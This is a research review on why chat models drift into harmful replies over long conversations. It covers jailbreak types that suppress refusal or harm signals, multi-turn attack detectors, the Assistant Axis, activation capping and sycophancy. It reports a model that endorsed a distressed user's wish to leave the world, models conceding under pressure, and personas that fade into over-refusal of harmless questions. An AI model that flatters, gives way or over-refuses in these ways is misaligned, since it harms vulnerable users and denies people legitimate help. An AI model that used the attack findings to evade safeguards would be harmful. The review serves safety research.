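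*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal and harm signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of single-prompt attack. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Reworded requests suppressed the harm signal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. The harm signal was strong while the model wrote its replies to the persona prompts and reworded requests, but apparently too late to stop those replies.

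That result seems to conflict with the Microsoft study, in which the harmful reply itself looked benign. Escalating conversations may hide harm more thoroughly than single prompts do, or the two teams may have measured different things. Chua and colleagues did not analyse long conversations, and applying their separate measures of harm and refusal to the Microsoft conversations would test these explanations directly. None of these studies measured the assistant's character, which researchers measure using another direction, the Assistant Axis.

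### Whether the text reveals the user's intent

A model might comply because the conversation contains no sign of what the user intends. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues, in its review of earlier attacks, that scoring a single prompt can't capture an intention that the user has split across several turns. But if a detector can recognise the intention from the whole conversation, the conversation does contain evidence of it, and the model fails in how it uses that evidence.

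Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built such a detector at the security company Zscaler. It summarises each turn separately and then analyses how the turns relate to each other. They tested it on 14,038 conversations, of which about 42% were adversarial:

| Detector | Adversarial conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
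|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, given the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler, turn summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Zscaler, full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The averaged version ignores the order of the turns but still flagged three quarters of the adversarial conversations. Much of the evidence is therefore in individual turns, and most of the rest is in how the turns relate to each other.

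However, some of that evidence may come from harmful replies the assistant has already given. In the training data, a conversation counted as adversarial if any of the assistant's replies contained harmful content, and the detector can use every reply except the last to make its decision. The main results also cover complete conversations, so they don't show how early the detector would give a warning.

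Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when adversarial conversations are rare. An alarm from the full detector multiplies the odds that a conversation is adversarial by 92.1/2.8, or about 33. If one conversation in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 3% of alarms are correct.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, tested early warning directly. To stop their detector from relying on the subject of a conversation, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic as each adversarial one, with a similar number of turns. The detector takes Qwen2.5-7B's activations just before each reply, converts them into a risk score and adds up the scores as log-odds:

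G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

Here Λ_t is the log-odds of risk at turn t, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. The detector raises an alarm when the total G passes a threshold. If G is close to the threshold, the detector also simulates the next few turns and may raise the alarm sooner.

Because the total can't fall below zero, an innocent opening doesn't offset later increases. Suppose ten harmless messages each contribute −1 after subtracting κ, and the next ten each contribute +1. An ordinary sum would fall to −10 and then return to zero, while the sum with a floor would stay at zero and then rise to 10. An ordinary sum works well when a user's intent is fixed and visible throughout, but the floor works better when the intent changes or first shows itself partway through. A long innocent opening could easily mislead a model that kept an ordinary running total, although nobody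 has shown that chat models keep one.

On three test sets, the detector raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful reply. It flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of the harmless conversations, and it would rank an adversarial conversation as riskier than a harmless one about 91% of the time. Five systems that judged each turn separately raised their alarms, on average, only after the harmful reply. When Yan and colleagues removed the running total, warnings on their main test set came 1.49 turns before the harmful reply instead of 1.11, but false alarms rose from 7.9% to 13.8%.

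This detector used the activations of the model under attack, so the model already contained information that distinguished adversarial conversations before it complied. A classifier trained on single exchanges can therefore label a reply benign even though a detector trained on whole conversations would detect the danger. This interpretation calls for caution because the detector's own trained layers may compute something that the chat model never does, and because GPT-4o's harmless conversations may have differed from the adversarial ones in style as well as intent.

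### Making the model weigh the user's intent

A more direct test is to have the model assess the user's intent before it answers. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a short assessment before each reply. The model lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation, then scores a benign and an adversarial interpretation of the user's intent from 1 to 10. It combines these into an overall risk score and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline.

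After the training, the average success rate across seven multi-turn attack methods fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. For the two methods absent from the training data, it fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. The model still fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, compared with 93.0% before. The strongest competing defence allowed 31.4% of attacks to succeed and fully answered only 53.1% of the harmless requests, so part of its protection came from refusing more requests in general.

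The trained model detected signs of manipulation at 4% of first turns in adversarial conversations and at 85% of seventh turns. The rate stayed near zero throughout harmless conversations, so the increase wasn't just a response to conversation length. Some of the increase may be a selection effect, though. In at least some of the attack methods, a conversation ends once the attack succeeds, so those that reach a seventh turn are more likely to be ones in which the model detected signs of manipulation.

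Given these results and those from the detectors, a lack of evidence probably does not explain most successful escalations. It is less clear whether the original Llama recognised the user's intent but failed to act on it, or never recognised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the assessments that Miah and colleagues used for training, so the training may have taught Llama to recognise manipulation as well as to respond to it. Asking the original Llama for the same assessment would help to distinguish between these two possibilities.

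## How the assistant's character shifts

The studies of escalating conversations looked in a model's activations for signs of harm or of the user's intent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the other hidden variable, the character the model is playing. They found a direction in the activations that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant character, and named it the Assistant Axis. In long conversations on some subjects, models moved away from the assistant end of this axis even though the user had no hostile aim.

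### How the axis is computed and read

Lu and colleagues studied three open-weight chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each answer took on the role fully, partly or not at all.

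For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of the answers that took it on. They did the same for the default assistant, using answers to the same questions with no role assigned. The axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

Assistant Axis = default assistant's average − mean of the averages for fully adopted roles

To measure where each reply in a conversation falls on the axis, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the reply and projected the average onto the axis. A high value means the reply's activations resemble the default assistant's.

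A principal component analysis of the roles gives better evidence that this direction matters than the subtraction alone, since subtracting any two different averages gives a direction. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end of this component, but well inside the range of roles on the other components. The first component and the Assistant Axis also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer (1 would mean identical directions).

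The axis seems to predate safety training. When the researchers steered pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama towards the assistant end of it, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant might, and less often with a religious purpose.

### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users seeking help with coding, help with writing, emotional support or a philosophical discussion about AI. Each simulated user had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject with each tested model.

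All three tested models drifted slightly during coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This was true whichever model played the user. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical instructions kept the models close to the assistant character. They moved away from it when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed them to reflect on their own nature or asked them to write in a particular voice.

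In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. Llama was cautious at first, then claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. Its position on the axis fell slowly throughout. This drift required no adversarial prompt, and it is close to the failure OpenAI described in long conversations about suicide.

Simulated users can drift too, which complicates these experiments. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that when a model played a user in conversations of 20 to 40 messages, its activations moved away from the user role as the conversation went on. Owiredu-Ashley's simulated opponent, which began thanking the model it was supposed to attack, may be an example. Lu and colleagues had people check that their conversations read naturally, but still recommend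 repeating the study with human users.

### Position on the axis and later harmful replies

Lu and colleagues separately tested whether models were more likely to give harmful replies when they were far from the assistant character. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The first reply's position relative to the assistant character correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second replies (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, depending on the model).

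Position on the axis accounted for between 15% and 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Models that started near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful replies, but those far from it often behaved well. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character but not which character has replaced it. For example, an angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful replies.

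This correlation doesn't establish a cause. The role prompt was still in the context at the second turn, so it could have produced both the low position and the harmful reply.

### The latest message or the accumulated history

Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on where the model was before. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53–77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. In the Bayesian account, by contrast, each message adds its evidence to the running log-odds, so if position followed this total, the latest message should help to predict the change.

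This evidence against slow accumulation is limited because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. A message from late in a therapy-like conversation reveals the subject and often how far the conversation has gone, so it can predict the assistant's position even if the earlier conversation is causing the shift.

Similarity between successive messages could also explain the low figure for change. Suppose that position depended only on the latest message plus random noise, that the message explained 65% of the variation in position, and that the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.5. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variation in the change. But a model that accumulated evidence quickly and then levelled off could produce similar figures, because most of the later changes would be noise.

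One of the case studies suggests that a conversation's history matters. Qwen adopted the persona of a broker dealing in inside information and answered several unethical requests. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought its position back to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the attempts. This return is also evidence against the Waluigi argument that a model stays bad once it has turned bad, although it comes from only one conversation.

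### Activation capping

If drift away from the assistant causes harmful replies, preventing the drift should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, h stays the same.

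The researchers set the minimum at roughly the position of an average default reply and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 adversarial prompts covering 44 categories of harm. Each prompt told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply. Without this minimum, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, and to no more than 4.5% of the same kinds of questions asked without a persona.

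Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies in Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%), with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the capping settings after comparing many combinations on these same measures, so the trade-off might be worse in a new test. Even a 60% reduction from the original rates would leave around 26–35% of replies harmful, far more than the models produce without a persona prompt.

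The experiment is stronger evidence of causation than the correlation because it changed only the activations and kept the prompts the same. Steering results support the same conclusion. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) gave Qwen a persona prompt with harmful requests in nine languages. Steering the model towards the assistant persona cut the rate of clear, useful help with those requests from 51% to 23%, and steering it away raised the rate to 58%.

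The axis could include a general tendency to be cautious as well as the assistant's character. It probably isn't just a refusal signal, because the models that Lu and colleagues steered towards the assistant mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. The adversarial prompts all assigned a persona, so the results may not apply to escalating conversations that never mention one. The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies that replayed the user's original messages with capping switched on. The capped Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

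The axis also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues computed it separately in 31 languages and found that its similarity to the English version ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, Qwen's ordinary replies fell below the minimum set for English, so capping with the English settings would alter the model even when nothing was wrong. The team used machine translations that no person had checked, but two Swahili runs agreed closely (0.89), so random variation is unlikely to explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

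### Drift in real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that a model's manner can change even during coding. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, copied the context at various points and asked the model unrelated questions in each copy, such as which programming language it liked best. A model might say it had no preferences in a fresh conversation but choose Python after a long session.

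Another model scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the trained assistant. The control replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Of 23 models tested on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after it than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average drop was only 0.165 points, and judge models from different families gave conflicting results on whether there was any drop. Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.2 points, while GPT-6's hardly changed.

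The shift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the kind of text in the context seems to matter more than how the conversation developed. Ding and colleagues measured tone and expressed preferences, not harmful replies, and a model that says it likes Python may still be just as likely to refuse a dangerous request.

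### Assigned personas fade

Long conversations can also move a model *towards* its default character. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned seven models eight fictional personas, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each cut, which separates the effect of the conversation history from that of the final message.

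The personas faded as the dialogue grew longer, and the models' replies came to resemble those they gave with no persona. Models with a persona were at first more likely to answer unsafe questions than models without one, but they gradually refused more of them and approached the default refusal rate. The personas faded faster when the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character. This fits Lu and colleagues' conversations, in which similar messages kept models close to the assistant.

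A fixed mixture of characters does not easily explain why the personas faded even in the interviews. Under that view, every reply in character should be further evidence for that character and strengthen it, much as biographical facts did in the experiments on persona adoption. The fading fits better with an explanation in which evidence loses influence over time while the default character keeps its full strength in the model's weights. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some.

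Fading also led models in the interviews to increasingly refuse harmless questions, such as how to stage a massacre for a television show. More refusals over a long conversation therefore don't always mean better judgement about harm.

### Reading that shifts stated beliefs

Context can change a model's answers even if nobody assigns it a role or argues with it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to support or oppose 51 political statements, on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures, or searched for material themselves, and answered again. These are the shares of answers that changed:

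| Model | After reading long texts | After doing research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

After the long texts, answers generally moved towards the politics of the material. Some answers could have changed by chance between the two times a question was asked, but GPT-5's low rate after research suggests that chance explains little of its 13.5%. The models' weights did not change, although AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, opens by describing Grok 4 as trained on the texts.

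Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative texts, while any shift with progressive texts tended to appear early. Geng and colleagues also hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each political question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. Giving the models only those sentences didn't reliably reproduce the shifts either. The researchers therefore attribute the change to the overall framing of the texts rather than to particular facts or arguments. We would expect this if the models were inferring a general viewpoint from the context, though the similarity measure used to select the sentences may have missed some that contained relevant information.

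The study shows that harmless reading can shift a model's stated views, such as its opinion on gun control. It does not show that this reading makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon, or that it moves the model along the Assistant Axis.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues argue that a language model learns many characters, that post-training makes one of them, the Assistant, the default, and that the Assistant's traits largely determine how a chat model behaves. They call this view the persona selection model. They cite the Assistant Axis as evidence because it exists before post-training and the default assistant is at one end of it.

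In some experiments, models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. One explanation is that training raises the probability of whatever character would have written the code, such as a malicious programmer. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same output is weak evidence of the writer's character, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear. The text in a conversation could have a similar effect by changing which character best explains it.

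Under this theory, the assistant's default character could be unstable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a related argument that developers never fully define the assistant, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Those gaps may matter most in emotional or philosophical conversations.

Marks and colleagues describe ways a model's behaviour might not all come from the Assistant character. Post-training might add a simple mechanism for switching between characters, and the switching could serve an aim that none of the characters has. The model might also simulate a whole story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, so the assistant's character at the start would be a poor guide to its later behaviour. They also expect that much more post-training could make models less dependent on characters learned in pre-training,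 although they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

Some failures don't seem to involve a change of character. Strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with harmful requests, and asking a model to repeat one word many times can make it produce text resembling its training data. Marks and colleagues attribute the first failure to flaws in how the model simulates the Assistant, and the second to the simulation breaking down. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because any behaviour that doesn't suit the Assistant could be explained as either a different character or a flaw in the simulation. Measuring a model's position on the axis during many-example prompts and escalating conversations would help test the theory. If the model often gave harmful replies while staying close to the assistant's end, a change of character, at least as the axis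 measures it, couldn't be the main cause.

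## Explanations that need no hidden variable

The Bayesian accounts attribute harmful output to the model's estimate of a hidden variable, such as the user's intent or the assistant's character. Several rival explanations involve no such estimate. They attribute the output to gaps in training, the limits of attention, a learned habit of agreeing with users, or competition between parts of the network.

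### Safety training on short conversations

If a model's refusal training consists mostly of single requests, the model may fail to refuse at the fortieth turn of a conversation, which looks nothing like the training examples. The circuit-breaker defence, trained on single exchanges, stopped most single-prompt attacks but only about half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' escalating conversations.

*SaFeR-Steer* reports a similar gap in models that handle images as well as text. Models safety-trained on single exchanges did well on single-turn tests, but their safety fell by over 40% in multi-turn ones. Training on multi-turn conversations produced a model that did well on both. But the training format may not explain the whole gap, because a user with several turns also gets several attempts.

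*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) found that in successful attacks, the models tended to answer during a dialogue even when they recognised the harmful intention. The researchers added a training stage that taught the models a template for refusing, followed by reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, and safety improved on several benchmarks. About 40% of the data for the first stage was health and financial advice without any refusals, presumably so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. If the models already recognised the user's intent, they needed to learn to act on it in the middle of a conversation, not to estimate it better.

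The training and Bayesian explanations predict different effects from a harmless conversation history. If unfamiliar length is the problem, a long discussion of gardening should make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request that follows it. Under the Bayesian explanation with a fixed mixture, the same discussion should have no effect on compliance if both components are equally likely to produce it.

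### Early text that loses influence

A harmless history should also affect whether a model produces harmful output if instructions and early text lose influence as the context grows. Language models draw on earlier text through attention heads, components that each compute a weighted average over the tokens so far. A head gives every token a score, then calculates its weight by taking the exponential of the score and dividing by the total for all tokens. The weights add up to 1, so each new token reduces the weight left for the others. If all tokens had equal scores, a safety instruction of 100 tokens would get 10% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 100,000.

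Dilution isn't inevitable, because real attention scores are far from equal. A single token can keep half the weight against 100,000 others if its score is higher than theirs by about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. Whether safety instructions keep such high scores has to be measured.

Refusal rates did not fall steadily in the tests with longer contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added padding to the contexts of AI agents. Performance had dropped sharply by the time contexts reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept over a million, but refusal rates shifted unpredictably and rose significantly in some models. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals.

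*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions that rest on a false premise. Claude Haiku refused to answer 0% of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. The models did not become more likely to accept the false premise. These requests weren't harmful, and a model that declines because it can't keep track of a long document may still comply with a dangerous request. But the results are evidence against the idea that length alone makes models compliant.

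Dilution should also weaken an adversarial user's first messages, but it can't weaken refusals that come from the model's weights. It is therefore a better explanation for system prompts losing their effect than for failures of safety training.

### Training that rewards agreement

Post-training rewards replies that people prefer, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. The resulting tendency to side with the user, called sycophancy, offers a simple explanation of why persistence works. Each complaint should make a sycophantic model more likely to comply, whereas a Bayesian model should become more likely to refuse as its earlier refusals accumulate.

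The two explanations differ most clearly when the user adds nothing new. A word-for-word repeat of the last message contains almost no new evidence, so it should barely affect a Bayesian model, but it could still make a sycophantic one more likely to give in. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test that comes close to this, called SYCON Bench. In one setting, the model has to defend an assigned position for five rounds while the user repeats the same generic disagreement. The test records when the model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides.

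*FIGS* criticises SYCON Bench for never giving the model a good reason to change its position. The benchmark would therefore count both resisting empty pressure and ignoring a valid argument as success. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's previous reply. This is closer to how a persistent user behaves, but new challenges may contain new arguments, which makes it harder to tell whether the model gave in to pressure or was persuaded.

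More turns don't always produce more sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looked for sycophancy in the written reasoning of models that answer questions about images. For Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were about 41 times higher under single-turn pressure than under multi-turn pressure. Multi-turn pressure raised the odds only on PathVQA, a dataset of questions about pathology images, by a factor of about 2.4.

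A single habit of agreeing doesn't explain the results in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) either. The models that gave in most to a user's stated opinion were not generally the ones that gave in most when a user disputed their answer. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was undecided than on those where it was certain. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, so explaining it doesn't require weak convictions that yield to pressure. Evidence worth 2 nats raises a probability from 50% to 88%, but from 2% to only 13%.

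Another result from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* is harder to reconcile with the Bayesian account. Text planted in the context to commit the model to an answer made it favour that answer when nobody objected, but on average did little to stop it from giving way when the user pushed back. If earlier refusals have just as little effect, that would help explain why persistent users succeed. However, these experiments measured answers to questions, and a model that gives way on a fact won't necessarily give way on a request for a weapon.

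### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Pre-training teaches a model to continue whatever text it receives, while safety training teaches it to stop and refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this conflict in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It compared two layouts of the same harmful requests, one that the models usually refused and one that the models answered more often.

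To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced one head's activations during the first layout with its activations during the second and measured how much the model's output changed. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, had a large effect. The researchers then switched off each of these in turn. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful replies more common, and a continuation head if switching it off made them less common.

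Strengthening the two groups had opposite effects. These are the rates of harmful replies from Llama when the researchers multiplied the activations of three heads by five:

| Harmful requests | Unchanged | Safety heads strengthened | Continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 (520 requests) | 16% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| Set 2 (100 requests) | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| Set 3 (100 requests) | 58% | 16% | 92% |

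They also built a defence that favours words that become more likely when the safety heads are strengthened over words that become more likely when the continuation heads are strengthened. On the third set, it reduced the rate of harmful replies from 58% to 10% in Llama and from 68% to 7% in Qwen. Using randomly chosen heads instead left the rates at 53% and 67%, so the benefit depended on which heads were used.

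The term "safety head" covers more than one function. To separate recognising harm from the habit of refusing, the team asked the models to give an accepting answer to harmful requests and a refusing answer to harmless ones. Switching off Llama's safety heads cut its recognition of harmful requests from 89% to 51.5%. Switching off Qwen's left recognition at 97.1%, and strengthening them made Qwen worse at the reversed task, as expected if they promote refusal itself.

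If this competition determines the reply, the text just before the reply should matter more than the total amount of evidence. Dai and Patel found order effects that fit this prediction better than they fit a fixed mixture. But Deng and colleagues tested single prompts and replies of at most 32 tokens, and they leave open whether the same heads matter in multi-turn attacks.

### A tipping point within one attention head

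Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to derive a sudden change in a model's behaviour from the arithmetic of attention. Their PNAS Nexus paper, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), reduces a language model to a single "effective" attention head. An earlier preprint, *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), gives the formula and a worked example.

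Each kind of content is a vector, or list of numbers. A is a neutral prompt, B is good output and D is bad output. The dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) measures how strongly they match. At each step, the head averages the vectors of the text so far, giving more weight to those that match the latest one. The next output is whichever candidate has the largest dot product with that average.

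Suppose the prompt favours B, so the model starts with good output. Each B then joins the context. If B·D is larger than B·B, every B in the context favours D slightly more than it favours B, and enough of them will outweigh the prompt. The number of good outputs before the change is

n* = [(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B)]

rounded up to a whole number. The exponentials come from the attention weights. For longer prompts, the top of the fraction becomes a sum over everything in the prompt.

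In the preprint's example, A is (0.383, −0.321), B is (0.820, 0) and D is (0.866, 0.500), each with a third entry of zero. The numerator is 0.196, the prompt's advantage for good output, and the denominator is 0.074, the amount by which each good output reduces that advantage. Two good outputs reduce it by 0.148 and three by 0.222, which is more than 0.196. The fourth output is therefore bad, and later outputs stay bad because D matches itself better than it matches B.

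As in the log-odds calculation, steady contributions eventually overcome a starting advantage. The difference is that good replies make harmful output more likely here, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' mixture they make it less likely. A conversation with only good replies and neutral questions would test the two explanations against each other.

The formula also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If B and D have the same length, B·D can't exceed B·B, so the output never switches from good to bad. In the example, D has a length of 1 and B has a length of only 0.82. Real models rescale their vectors between layers, so the formula predicts a switch in them only if such differences in length survive.

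Johnson and Huo argue that the other layers strengthen the effect. In the open models they examined, the gap between the competing dot products grew up to 617-fold from the first layer to the second-to-last. The PNAS Nexus paper reports that the formula predicted the type of shift in 94% of unambiguous cases across six models, with no constants fitted to the data.

That percentage rests on very few cases. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), by the same authors, describes 18 combinations of model and prompt, using six models with 124 million to 410 million weights. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the 16 cases that weren't close to the boundary. It was right in 16 of all 18 cases, but predicting immediate tipping every time would have been right in 13. A method with that rule's 72% accuracy would get 16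 or more right by luck about 9% of the time.

A larger study, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from real conversations with 19 people whom such conversations had harmed. The share of bad content earlier in a conversation was the best predictor of a bad next reply (odds ratio 4.7). Conversation length made almost no difference (1.04), which is further evidence against explanations based on length alone. But the Bayesian account also predicts that bad content leads to more bad content. The same pattern would also appear if some users simply steered most of their conversations towards harmful subjects.

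Critics doubt that the model applies to modern assistants. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield compares it to explaining a car by studying one spark plug. He objects that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the researchers tested the formula only on old, basic models. Johnson replies that those models share the basic design of frontier systems and that some had billions of weights. According to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, the formula also does worse when several answers compete or the meaning depends on a negation, such as "the Earth is not flat".

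### Drift that levels off

Johnson and Huo's model predicts a sudden change, whereas Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, predict that behaviour wanders from its starting point and then settles. They measured how far a model's predicted words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. Their equation for the divergence D at the next turn is

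D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic change at the current level of divergence, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, it acts as a restoring force, and D fluctuates around an equilibrium.

Suppose each turn adds 2 units of divergence and removes 20% of the existing total. The divergence settles at 10, where the gain and the loss are equal. If nothing were removed, it would reach 100 after 50 turns. If a single reminder lowers the settled divergence by 5 units, it returns to within about half a unit of its old level after ten turns. In a fixed mixture, the same reminder would count as evidence permanently.

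One of the team's experiments had models rewrite a passage over eight turns, always in three bullet points and a formal academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly informal style. To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + b × D, to the change in divergence from one turn to the next. The equilibrium is −a/b, the point where the expected change is zero:

| Model | Slope b | Equilibrium | Slope b, with reminders | Equilibrium, with reminders |
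|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Random noise is a simpler explanation for the negative slopes than a restoring force. If the divergence at each turn were independent noise around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. Several of the slopes are close to that. The slope of −2.44 is a problem for the restoring-force theory, because each deviation from the equilibrium would lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, and the divergence would never settle. However, the measured divergence did not grow uncontrollably within eight turns.

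Reminders lowered the fitted equilibrium for GPT-4.1 and the smaller Llama but not for the larger Llama. They worked more consistently in a second experiment, where models played customers of shops and airlines. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns cut the average divergence by 6–12%. Another model rated how well the replies matched the customer's goal, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In some cases the drift resumed afterwards, as the equation predicts.

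None of these users was trying to obtain harmful output. Dongre and colleagues studied how models lose track of the context, which they distinguish from departing from intended values. An adversarial user could raise the plateau by pushing harder. In the example above, adding 6 units per turn instead of 2 raises it from 10 to 30, so drift can level off and still leave the model producing harmful output.

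### Which explanations can be true together

A Bayesian description of how a model's probabilities change can be compatible with a circuit description of the parts that change them. Attention heads add their outputs together, so if continuation heads raised the score of a compliant reply a little for each compliant example in the prompt, the total could behave much like a sum of log likelihood ratios. The heads that Deng and colleagues found would then help explain how a model carries out the updating, a question Bigelow and colleagues left open. Researchers could test this by adding examples one at a time and checking whether the activity of those heads follows the log-odds.

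The drift equation is also compatible with Bayesian updating if evidence fades. If log-odds lose a fixed share of their value with each sentence, they level off in the same way. A plateau is therefore consistent with both fading evidence and a restoring force unrelated to beliefs.

Evidence may have so much influence in long conversations because models are trained on short ones. Ordinary safety training might lower the prior for bad behaviour without teaching the model to disregard a long run of bad examples. When Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model on prompts containing such runs, each example had less effect, which is consistent with both explanations.

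Sycophancy is harder to classify because a model might learn to infer what the user wants to hear, which would be another hidden variable, or it might simply learn to concede when the user objects. If it is inferring the user's wishes, a clear statement that the user wants an honest answer should reduce the effect of later pressure. The statement should have much less effect if the model has only learned a fixed habit of conceding.
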